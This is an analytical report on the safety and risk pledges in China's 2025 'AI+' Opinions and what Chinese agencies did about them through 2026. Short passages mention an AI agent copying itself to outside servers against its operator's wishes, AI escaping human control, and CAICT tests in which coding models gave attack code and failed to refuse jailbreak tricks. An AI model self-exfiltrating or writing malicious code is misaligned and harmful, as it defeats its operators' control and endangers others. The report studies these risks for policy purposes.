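# Safety and risk-governance pledges in China's August 2025 "AI+" Opinions, and what became of them

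## The AI+ Opinions: a plan to spread AI through the economy

On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published "Opinions on Deeply Implementing the 'AI+' Action", which officials cite as State Council Document No. 11 of 2025. The document gives orders for carrying out AI+ (人工智能+, often "AI Plus" in English), the government's programme to spread artificial intelligence through every industry, public services and government itself. The name of a sector can follow the plus sign, as in AI+manufacturing, AI+healthcare and AI+energy. Nearly all of the text concerns adoption, while one paragraph near the end and a few scattered clauses concern risk.

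### What State Council "opinions" are

"Opinions" (意见) are a form of official instruction, not a statute. The State Council (2025) addressed these to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and province-level municipalities, and to its own ministries, commissions and agencies. Those bodies must fit the measures to local conditions and "ensure effective execution and tangible results", while the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates. Companies and citizens get no direct orders. The State Council "encourages" firms and "supports" universities, and sets no penalty for those who do nothing.

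Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policymaking at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares such documents to American executive orders in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, but says they are vaguer and that far more people are expected to respond. He calls the mechanism "call and response". The leadership announces that a technology is a priority and lists hundreds of things that might advance it. Ministries, mayors and university presidents then choose which to act on, because officials who respond can expect better performance marks and faster promotion, and private investors follow the subsidies. After the national AI plan of 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on camera. Many such projects were individually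 a waste of money, but Sheehan, who watched that campaign up close, still thinks it sped up the industry's development.

The response to the Opinions began quickly. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued a plan for AI in the energy sector in the first week of September 2025. Other ministries and provinces followed. The NDRC had a head start because, according to Sheehan, it had also written the Opinions.

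### From slogan to national programme

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, the "AI+" formula goes back to "Internet Plus", a 2015 strategy for moving offline business onto the internet that included AI only as its eleventh sub-item. Local governments were the first to try the "AI+" label. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, traces it to a Shanghai pilot zone in 2019 and to Beijing's plans for "AI+health" in 2020.

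"AI+" entered national policy in March 2024, when the premier called for an "AI+" action and internationally competitive digital industries in the government work report, the annual statement of priorities delivered to the legislature. China Electronics News' *全产业链推动实施“人工智能+”行动* (2024) noted that the phrase was new to the work report. The 2025 report repeated it and put more stress on combining digital technology with China's manufacturing strengths. On 31 July 2025 the State Council approved the Opinions at a meeting that called for large-scale, commercial use of AI. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that the meeting also called for better security capabilities. The document is dated 21 August and was published on 26 August.

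The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has since called for the full implementation of AI+, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026).

### Structure and targets

The State Council divided the work into six areas of action. They are:

- science and technology, from large models for research to new methods in philosophy
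- industry, which here includes farming and services
- consumption, such as connected cars, AI phones and companion apps
- people's livelihoods, meaning work, schooling and health care
- governance, from city management and public security to government paperwork
- global cooperation, with help for poorer countries and a central role for the United Nations

Eight "basic supports" follow, numbered 7 to 14: models, data, computing power, conditions for applications, open source, talent, policy and regulation, and safety capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is absent from the document. Sheehan takes this as a sign that the Party's priority is applying existing AI. The draft Five-Year Plan outline of March 2026 did propose to "explore development paths" for AGI, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital,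 intelligent development* (2026).

The Opinions set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. By 2027, AI is to be deeply integrated with the six areas, and the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and agents is to exceed 70%. Smart terminals are devices such as AI phones, computers, cars and robots. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. By 2030, the rate is to exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of growth. By 2035, China is to have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and an intelligent society.

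It is unclear what the 70% is a percentage of. The Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses the same phrase for both years, 应用普及率, roughly "rate of uptake in use", and applies it to "smart terminals, agents and other applications". That could mean the share of people or firms that use them, or the share of devices sold. Geopolitechs reads the target as 70% of people in China. Scott Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, reads the 2030 figure as applications across 90% of "wide swaths" of the economy. Sheehan asked a number of people, some of them Chinese with a legal or policy background, whether the rates refer to the six areas or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text isn't clear. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, also found no guidance on measurement.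 The city of Chongqing nevertheless brought the targets forward. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) sets targets of over 70% by 2026 and over 80% by 2027.

Official statistics give some idea of adoption, but none measures the target as written. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counts people who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It found 515 million in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025), and 602 million in December, or 42.8%, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported that by the end of June 2026 the number had passed 700 million and the rate 50%. Wang's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026) shows that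 this last figure is an estimate. Among internet users alone, the December 2025 rate would be about 54%. If the target means people, and if use keeps growing by about seven points every half-year, China would pass 70% of the population around the end of 2027. But 76% of users use generative AI to ask questions, which is far from the "deep integration" that the State Council ordered.

In July 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's high-technology department, gave a much higher figure, putting the overall penetration of AI in "key industries" above 80% (Zhu and Zhang, *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*, 2026). Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) repeated the figure on 1 December. Neither report explains which industries count, or whether a factory with one AI camera on one production line counts as penetrated. The figure also uses a different Chinese term, 渗透率,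 from the 2027 target, so it cannot show that China has already met the target. Wang's device figures are easier to interpret. Chinese shipments of AI phones, AI computers and similar devices passed 100 million in 2025, and the NDRC expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026.

### How the State Council means to speed adoption

Some of the incentives are financial. The State Council promised fiscal support, government procurement and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return. The NDRC followed on 29 August 2025 with a roadmap of funding and reforms. According to Zhu's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*, the roadmap was also meant to prevent "disorderly competition", which is common when the central government issues a call and others respond.

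Other measures make it easier for firms to try AI. National pilot bases gather computing power, models and data for one industry, test AI systems in real conditions, and turn what works into standards that other firms can adopt. More than 30 existed by July 2026. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, with 20 demonstration projects planned. State-owned enterprises have opened over 1,000 "application scenarios", which are real tasks and sites where AI can be used. Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026) reports that the NDRC wants to start the next round with mining, work at height and disaster rescue, because it thinks AI should first take over work that is dangerous, dirty or exhausting.

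The State Council also called for better systems of "trial-and-error and fault tolerance". This may matter to Chinese officials as much as money. Sheehan calls it "policy as permission", because an official who backs an AI project that fails can point to the Opinions and has a little less to fear.

Item 11 is devoted to open source. Developers of open-source AI release their models or code for anyone to download and adapt, so a hospital or factory can build on a model without paying for its development. The State Council wants to support open-source communities, pool models, tools and datasets, and reward those who contribute. It encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' recognition. It also wants projects with international influence, and lists open-source technology among the ways to help developing countries. Item 11 does not limit which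 models developers may release. The official line has since become slightly more even-handed. In July 2026 Wang spoke of open- and closed-source development prospering together.

### Doubts about delivery

Critics raised objections within two weeks. Sheehan's first is that local governments, which are supposed to do most of the work of responding to the plan, are short of cash. Land sales no longer fill their budgets, and fiscal revenue has fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies also fell, from a peak of about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Singer adds that venture funding for AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025. Sheehan's data, from a different provider, show 2025 running roughly level with 2024, so the two agree that there was a slump but disagree about whether it was still deepening.

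Their other objection, which seems the more durable of the two, is that AI is harder to adopt than the technology under Internet Plus. A restaurant only had to join a platform to take orders and payments. A hospital needs months or years to fit AI to its medical workflows, existing computer systems and regulation. Without that work, adoption stays shallow. A Zhejiang University professor quoted by the Jamestown Foundation called existing AI+ projects "superficial" in February 2025, before the Opinions came out.

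Sheehan also gives the counterarguments. The richest places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, still have money, and AI+ would start there anyway. Investors had been waiting for a clear political signal and now have one. No other country has so many factories so close to so many hardware engineers. Sheehan finds these arguments less convincing than the case against. He expects documents of this kind to have most of their effect in the first two years or so, which for the Opinions means until about August 2027.

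The NDRC conceded part of the criticism from the start. According to cnyes, a Taiwanese financial news site, the obstacles it listed were disagreement about what AI is good for, poor matching of supply and demand, and trouble with the "last mile" of putting systems to use. The last of these remained fourteen months later. According to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao of the State Council's Development Research Center argued in November 2026 that the main obstacles in manufacturing were strict demands on data and reliability, varied production settings, and cost, and that the limits of the models mattered less. This is close to Sheehan's point about integration. The rise in chatbot users does little to answer that point. The 10,000 advanced smart factories that the NDRC reports are better evidence, but they do not show how deeply AI has entered the rest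 of Chinese industry.

### The rules already in force

China had no general AI law when the Opinions appeared, but AI companies already worked under binding rules. Kwan Yee Ng's *AI Policy in China* (2024) lists three regulations, on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and the like) and generative AI services. Providers covered by these rules must test their own systems for a range of risks and file the results when they register with the lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This is the "security assessment and filing" that the State Council wants to "optimize". Ng, who works at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, explains that the tests largely follow a February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and that regulators had worried mainly about social stability and data security. In 2023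 the procedure amounted to a licence. The CAC held back the wide release of language models for eight months, and after that companies still waited months for approval. From 2024 the procedure moved towards simpler registration, Sheehan writes, and by August 2025 companies had registered 538 generative AI services, according to TechNode (2025).

Ng uses "safety self-assessment" where the English version of the Opinions has "security assessment". Both translate *anquan* (安全), which covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm. The translator of the State Council text explains in a note that they used their discretion each time to choose between "safety", "security" and "safety and security". An English reader therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether a Chinese official is concerned about accidents or attacks.

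## What the Opinions promise on safety and risk

The State Council put half of its safety promises in item 14, the last of the eight basic supports, and spread the rest through the document. Item 14 takes up 166 of the Chinese text's roughly 4,950 characters (3.4%), counting punctuation. It contains no figures or dates, unlike the adoption targets, which specify percentages and years.

### Item 14, clause by clause

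In the State Council text, two long sentences follow the heading 提升安全能力水平, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates as "Boost security capability levels".

The first opens by ordering safety capability (安全能力, *anquan nengli*) to be built in model algorithms, data resources, infrastructure and application systems. Because *anquan* covers protection from both accidents and attacks, and the State Council gives no examples, a ministry could meet this order with ordinary cybersecurity work.

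The Opinions next call for preventing risks from black-box models (黑箱), hallucination (幻觉) and algorithmic discrimination (算法歧视, which CSET renders as "bias"). A model is a black box when nobody can trace how it reached its output, and it hallucinates when it produces false statements that look like facts. These faults would worry a hospital or a bank about to install an AI system, so they fit a document about adoption. The list doesn't mention frontier risks, which are severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, deception and loss of human control. However, officials could add these later without contradicting the text, because the Chinese list ends in 等 ("and so on"), which the English version drops.

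The State Council then calls for stronger "forward-looking assessment" (前瞻评估), meaning looking for risks before they cause harm, and for monitoring and handling (监测处置) afterwards. The stated aim is for AI applications to be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy". The State Council does not say whether developers or the state should carry out the assessment, or whether a bad result should stop a release.

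The item's second sentence contains its most concrete promise, to "establish and improve" (建立健全) systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). That wording covers both creating new systems and improving existing ones, so an official can report progress either way. "Industry self-discipline" (行业自律) leaves part of the work to companies.

The item ends with two regulatory formulas. "Inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) means that regulators should give a new technology some room before they restrict it. "Categorised and graded management" (分类分级) means sorting AI uses by type and level of risk, with stricter handling for higher levels. The State Council sets no categories or levels and does not say whether a grade should depend on how a system is used or on what the model can do. The choice matters a good deal for frontier risks, because a very capable general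 chatbot could rank low if graded by use and high if graded by capability.

### Promises elsewhere in the document

Item 13 is mostly about money, and the "risk" in its opening lines is the risk of losing state capital. Its last two sentences concern AI itself. The State Council wants to improve laws, regulations and ethics codes (伦理准则) and to advance "legislative work related to the healthy development of AI", which is weaker than promising a general AI law. Concordia AI reported in issue 21 of its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), that the State Council's May 2025 legislative plan had already used almost the same phrase, and concluded that an AI law remained on the agenda but was not a priority.

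The Opinions promise, in the last sentence of item 13, to "optimize" (优化) security assessment and filing. That could mean testing for more dangers or reducing paperwork. Regulators had been simplifying the procedure since 2024, so the second meaning is at least as likely.

On global cooperation, the State Council pledges to "jointly assess and actively respond to AI application risks" (应用风险) and to keep AI development "safe, reliable, and controllable". It wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, but mentions no treaty, forum or date for the work on risk.

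The section on livelihoods also calls for 就业风险评估, "employment risk assessment". In CSET's translation, AI is a tool for carrying out the assessment. Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "employment-risk assessment of AI applications", which fits better because the rest of the sentence is about steering innovation towards new jobs and reducing the harm to existing ones. Sheehan thinks this sentence is very significant. Chinese policy scholars had ranked unemployment low among AI risks until quite recently, but protests by taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's robotaxis drew national attention. Sheehan had also heard rumours that the NDRC had commissioned a major study of the problem.

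### The other *anquan*: policing and online control

The longest passage on *anquan* in the Opinions is a 187-character clause in the section on governance, not item 14, and it is about using AI to keep order. The State Council wants more AI in workplace safety inspection, disaster relief, public security warnings and the management of public order (社会治安管理), and a greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". For the internet, it asks for "precise identification of information" and real-time handling of risks.

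This clause shares vocabulary with item 14, including the words for monitoring, warning and handling, but it has officials use AI to monitor people, places and posts rather than monitor AI itself. A new police camera network would be progress under this clause but would not show whether anyone had kept the promises in item 14. The one borderline phrase is a call for a public safety system that covers "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots", since rules for robots in public places could be AI safety in the ordinary sense.

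This second use of *anquan* has its own high-level support. The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, held a session on online governance in November 2025. In a note to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), CSET judges that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, sees AI as more a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet.

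Some press accounts don't distinguish rules for AI from uses of AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025) describes a single "four-in-one" system that includes both rules for AI and the use of AI for content review and rescue work. It also calls "upholding security and controllability" one of the Opinions' four fundamental principles, but in the Chinese text 安全可控 is the last of five watchwords in one sentence, after forward planning, systematic layout, sector-by-sector policy and openness. The article also discusses the risks of deepfakes, privacy leaks and AI-driven cyberattacks. The Opinions mention none of these, though a reader of the article could easily assume that the State Council had warned of them.

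### Ten pledges that can be checked

Apart from the policing clause, the Opinions contain ten pledges on safety and risk. The State Council set no deadline or metric for any of them and assigned none to a particular agency. The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates the whole plan, but it is an economic planning agency. The document does not mention the Cyberspace Administration of China.

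1. Build safety capability in algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications (item 14). Almost any security project would count.
2. Prevent risks from black-box models, hallucination and algorithmic discrimination (item 14). Without an error rate to compare against, nobody can show that prevention worked. Rules or standards aimed at these faults would be partial evidence.
3. Strengthen forward-looking assessment, monitoring and handling (item 14). A duty to test models for specified risks before release would be a clear case.
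4. Establish and improve systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (item 14). This is the easiest part of item 14 to check, because an incident-reporting channel or an emergency plan either exists or doesn't.
5. Manage AI by category and grade (item 14). Regulators would have to publish the categories and the grades.
6. Improve laws and regulations and advance legislation (item 13). The official record would settle this, though a small amendment to an existing law would be enough.
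7. Improve ethics codes (item 13). A new or revised code would do.
8. Optimise security assessment and filing (item 13). The CAC already runs the procedure, so the responsible agency is obvious even though the State Council does not name it. The direction of change is open.
9. Assess and respond to application risks jointly with other countries (global cooperation). Joint testing or shared incident reports would be good evidence, and a communiqué would be weak evidence.
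10. Assess the risks of AI applications to employment (livelihoods). A published assessment would be the obvious sign.

### Where the wording came from

Much of this language predates the Opinions by four months. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a "collective study session" on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. At these sessions, held roughly every six weeks, an outside expert lectures, the members discuss, and Xi gives a speech. The speech remains unpublished, but Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarises it. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, warning and response, the same three that item 14 lists. The Chinese readout uses the same twelve characters for them as item 14, in the same order.

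The State Council did not copy everything, and its changes mostly make the language milder.

| Xi Jinping, April 2025 | The Opinions, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Construct (构建) monitoring, warning and response systems | Establish and improve (建立健全) the same systems |
| Speed up (加紧) work on laws, policies, application norms and ethics codes | Improve (完善) laws, regulations and ethics codes |
| Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, as the purpose of the measures above | The same three adjectives, moved to the section on global cooperation |
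| "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | No equivalent |

In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI trace Xi's phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" back to the 2018 session. They found that his other, three-part phrase was new, but that ethics guidelines from 2021 and the national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, referred to similar mechanisms. Issue 20 of *AI Safety in China* (2025) reads "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a hint of concern about losing control of AI when the minister of state security uses it in an April 2025 essay. That may be right about the minister, but officials were already using the phrase in 2018, years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence that the drafters of the Opinions were thinking about loss of control.

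The other closely related document is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in late July 2025 and contains 13 proposals for international cooperation. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the safety proposals include risk assessment and emergency response, safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a framework for sharing information about threats, more research into how models work, and ways to trace misuse. The plan also proposes an "open source compliance system" and safety guidelines for open-source communities.

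Like the plan, the Opinions, published a month later, support the United Nations and poorer countries and promise joint risk assessment. They omit the plan's mutual recognition of tests, threat-sharing framework, tracing of misuse and compliance system for open source. So China proposed more specific safety measures to the rest of the world in July than the State Council ordered at home in August. But the plan came out under the conference's name, and Concordia AI could find no government body responsible for carrying it out, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

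The drafters very likely knew about frontier risks, which speakers raised at the same conference. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the NDRC, the body that drafted the Opinions, called for international work on frontier AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Zheng Nanning, the professor who had lectured to the Politburo in April, said that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng's research field is computer vision, and it is not publicly known whether his April lecture contained the same warning.

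### Routine language or a leadership priority?

One reason to read the safety text as routine is that little of it is new. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the April readout matched earlier Party messaging, with no mention of language models, agents or AGI. The State Council then toned down the April wording and placed it near the end of a growth plan. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) reported an NDRC official's explanation of the Opinions to the press. Its account was almost entirely about adoption and industry, and mentioned security risks in the last sentence. Science and Technology Daily gave the risks more space but described them as "stage-specific challenges" that better technology would resolve.

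Local officials also have stronger incentives to promote adoption than safety. If they choose which parts of a State Council document to act on, as Sheehan describes, they will choose the parts that bring investment and promotion. It is much easier for a mayor to take credit for an adoption rate than for an accident that didn't happen.

An earlier pledge had a disappointing result. In 2024 the Third Plenum, a major Party meeting on reform, called for an AI safety supervision system. Many observers expected a national institute that would test advanced models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). Instead, the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025. It was a coalition of existing institutions with no dedicated staff or budget, set up mainly to talk to foreigners. The article concludes that frontier safety is "a secondary priority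 to AI development and economic growth" in China, which is hard to dispute judging by the Opinions alone.

There is also a good argument for taking the passage seriously, based on how its wording spread. Xi Jinping, the general secretary, used a specific phrase in April, and by August the State Council had sent it to every province and ministry with instructions to produce results. AI Safety in China called the phrase one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. Singer went further in the DigiChina forum and read Xi's remarks as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* argues that State Council opinions "function as directive roadmaps" and that everyone down to individual companies must comply. That is an overstatement for companies, which get no orders, but closer to the truth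 for ministries. Ministries wrote the manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, expressly to carry out the Opinions.

On this view, the missing agencies and deadlines prove little, because most of the document lacks them. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the State Council also does not specify which activities the adoption drive requires. Sheehan's idea of "policy as permission" can also support caution. A CAC official who wants an emergency plan for AI incidents can now cite item 14, just as a mayor who wants a robot factory can cite the sections on industry. Because safety is part of the CAC's job, its officials have more reason than the mayor to act on item 14.

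Wagner and Zhou take a position between the two, arguing that Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. This also seems the best reading of the Opinions. The State Council gave those already working on safety a more authoritative text to cite but set them no new goal. Wagner and Zhou also caution that Chinese standards bodies already had detailed work plans by April 2025. Some new safety rules would therefore have appeared after August even without item 14, which makes the dispute hard to settle from later events.

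## First follow-through: standards, a law revision and local plans, September 2025 to March 2026

Three English-language sources supply most of the evidence on what Chinese authorities did next. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarises official documents and focuses mainly on frontier risks. Sheehan and Singer write longer analyses for the Carnegie Endowment. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese reports in his newsletter, ChinAI. Readers vote on what he translates next, so its coverage is not systematic.

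All three can miss things. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding repeated an earlier finding that a major Chinese safety benchmark had shrunk to little more than hallucination tests. Ding withdrew that finding in March 2026, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, because he had overlooked a detailed set of tests on coding models. Concordia AI belongs to a working group of TC260, so it is reporting on a body it takes part in, though its newsletter is fairly blunt about what TC260 leaves out.

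### The attribution problem

A harder problem is that much of this work began before August 2025. TC260 published a new risk framework 20 days after the Opinions came out and a guide to AI emergencies a week later. Committees do not draft such documents in three or four weeks, and the framework was a second edition.

Chinese sources also blur the order of events. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) presents the Opinions as the "top-level design" of Chinese AI safety policy, but the supporting actions it lists include a guide to safety standards from July 2025, a month before the Opinions were issued.

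The best simple test of whether a document follows from the Opinions is whether it cites them. This test is weak, because Chinese ministries routinely cite their superiors' documents, and an official can act on an instruction without citing it. But it does separate the industrial plans, most of which cite the Opinions, from the technical safety documents, which mostly have other origins.

### A risk framework with no legal force

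The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei took part. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, does not mention the Opinions. It traces the September 2024 first edition to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal.

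The document sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model that nobody can explain. Application risks arise in use, for example when criminals make deepfakes. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including lost jobs, energy use and, at the extreme, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

The framework also grades risk, which the Opinions do not. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, there are five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used.

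On severe risks the drafters went well beyond the Opinions. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe three changes that matter here:

- **Weapons.** The drafters warn that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They want developers to keep sensitive material of this kind out of training data.
- **Loss of control.** An appendix on trustworthy AI opens with the principle that humans should keep final decision-making authority at critical stages. For "extreme situations" the drafters propose circuit breakers and "one-click control", meaning ways to stop a system at once.
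- **Open models.** A flaw in a freely downloadable model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain such a model for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. The only remedy offered is better assessment of how flaws spread, which they find unsatisfying. It does nothing to stop someone retraining a model that is already public.

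The framework is a "technical document" that binds no one, and it covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which matter most. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless expect it to have effects, because the first edition did. Four months after that edition, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer also think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and companies, despite its official English translation, because the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week.

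Work on risk grading has moved more slowly. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for categorising and grading risks. By April 2026, TC260 had a dedicated AI safety working group, but the grading of AI applications was still on its list of drafting priorities for the year, according to AI Safety in China.

### What a company should do in an AI emergency

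On 22 September 2025 TC260 released a practice guide on responding to AI security incidents. The guide is close to what item 14 promises on monitoring, warning and emergency response, but AI Safety in China connects it to Xi Jinping's April call for such systems and to China's existing rules for cybersecurity incidents, which the guide follows closely.

The guide covers three types of incident. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, data incidents include leaks and the poisoning of training data, and cyberattacks include tampering with a model or taking a service offline. A company grades each incident from Level 1 ("especially major") to Level 4 ("general"), based on the importance of the services or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society.

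Suppose a company runs an AI assistant for hospital patients, and a badly configured database exposes the conversations of several million people. Under the guide, the company should already have a response team, set rules for escalating problems and run drills. It should also be monitoring traffic and the model's inputs and outputs, with automatic alerts, so it may notice the leak early. The leak is a data incident, and although the loss to the business may be modest, the data are sensitive and the social harm is large. TC260 gives the mass leakage of sensitive personal data as an example of a Level 2 ("major") incident. The company then activates its response plan, contains the damage (suspending the service if necessary) and reports to the regulator. It may also need to retrain the model if the model has absorbed material it should not have. Afterwards, the company audits what happened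 and revises its manuals and training.

This procedure is sensible for a leak but would work less well for frontier risks. TC260 lists the sharing of hacking techniques as an example of harmful content, but includes no other dangerous misuse and no loss of control. An AI agent that copied itself to outside servers against its operator's wishes would not fit clearly into any of the three types. The guide also covers what service providers should do, whereas a national system of warning and response would need the state to act on the reports. TC260's practice guides are also recommendations rather than regulations.

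AI Safety in China argues that the guide will still build capacity that officials could later apply to worse incidents. That seems right, at least for the reporting channels, which are hard to improvise in a crisis.

### An article of law that binds only the state

China revised its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, for the first time since the law took effect in 2017. The new Article 20, on AI, commits the state to support research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight, and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article does not mention the Opinions, but it clearly overlaps with their items 13 and 14.

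Article 20 creates no new duty for developers because it only says what the state will do, such as strengthen monitoring. It sits in the chapter on "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity", which sets out government action in general terms. The article names no specific danger, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. AI Safety in China reads it as a policy signal, and as a sign that Beijing would rather add AI clauses to existing laws than pass a general AI law.

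Some Chinese lawyers think this approach is failing. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model AI law, argued in an essay summarised by AI Safety in China that the current mix of principles and low-level rules is poorly coordinated and weakly enforced. Zhou wants China to pass a comprehensive law and then give the State Council the power to suspend AI development that poses extreme risks. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed.

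### What CAICT says it tests, and what it publishes

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. It proposes ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Under this scheme, loss of control over a future general AI gets "medium-low" priority because, although it would be extremely serious, it is unlikely soon. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. The report does not cover chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. AI Safety in China describes this omission as surprising, since CAICT's own president had publicly warned about such misuse.

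The report's most useful part is a set of tests on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Non-experts who asked the models for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks, and they resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

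These numbers are worrying, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them. But ChinAI dates the first release of the ratings to July 2025, so the August Opinions cannot have prompted the tests. CAICT also anonymises most of its results, so a company choosing a coding model cannot easily use them to avoid the worst ones.

CAICT has also measured hallucination, one of the three faults that item 14 lists. In its governance report, whose preface cites the Opinions, CAICT puts the rate above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. These figures are the nearest thing to a baseline, and repeating the same tests in 2027 would show whether the rates had fallen.

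On 10 February 2026 CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The benchmark dates from 2024 and already covered content, resistance to attacks, and applications. CAICT added agent safety, safety in specific settings (such as energy, finance and transport), and a "frontier" category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. ChinAI notes that the original version had some items of this frontier kind, on a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

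CAICT's actual tests are much narrower. Its published results in 2025 covered only hallucination and coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse a harmful task. For the next round, in June and July, CAICT invited companies to register for tests of coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and agents, among other things. None of the tests ChinAI highlights is aimed at deception or loss of control, and AI Safety in China could not tell when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks and publish the results. Companies also choose whether to take part. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that CAICT takes frontier risks seriously as a subject, but it has so far provided very little evidence about how Chinese models behave.

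### Sector and city plans: do safety promises get numbers?

The plans that ministries and cities wrote after August 2025 are the most direct follow-through, since most cite the Opinions. They are also easy to compare with the Opinions, because the ministries and cities could have added the safety targets that the State Council left out.

| Plan | Cites the Opinions? | Numbers for adoption | Numbers for safety |
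|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, September 2025 | Yes | By 2027: at least 5 specialised models in deep use and 10 demonstration projects | None among the headline targets |
| Government, October 2025 | No | None | None |
| Chongqing, December 2025 | Yes | Uptake above 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027 | None |
| Manufacturing, December 2025 | Yes | By 2027: 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical uses | None |
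| Chongqing, July 2026 | No | Uptake of 90% by 2030 | Two, both on content |

The energy plan, NDRC and NEA's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), includes 100 technical standards among its headline targets but sets no minimum number of safety standards.

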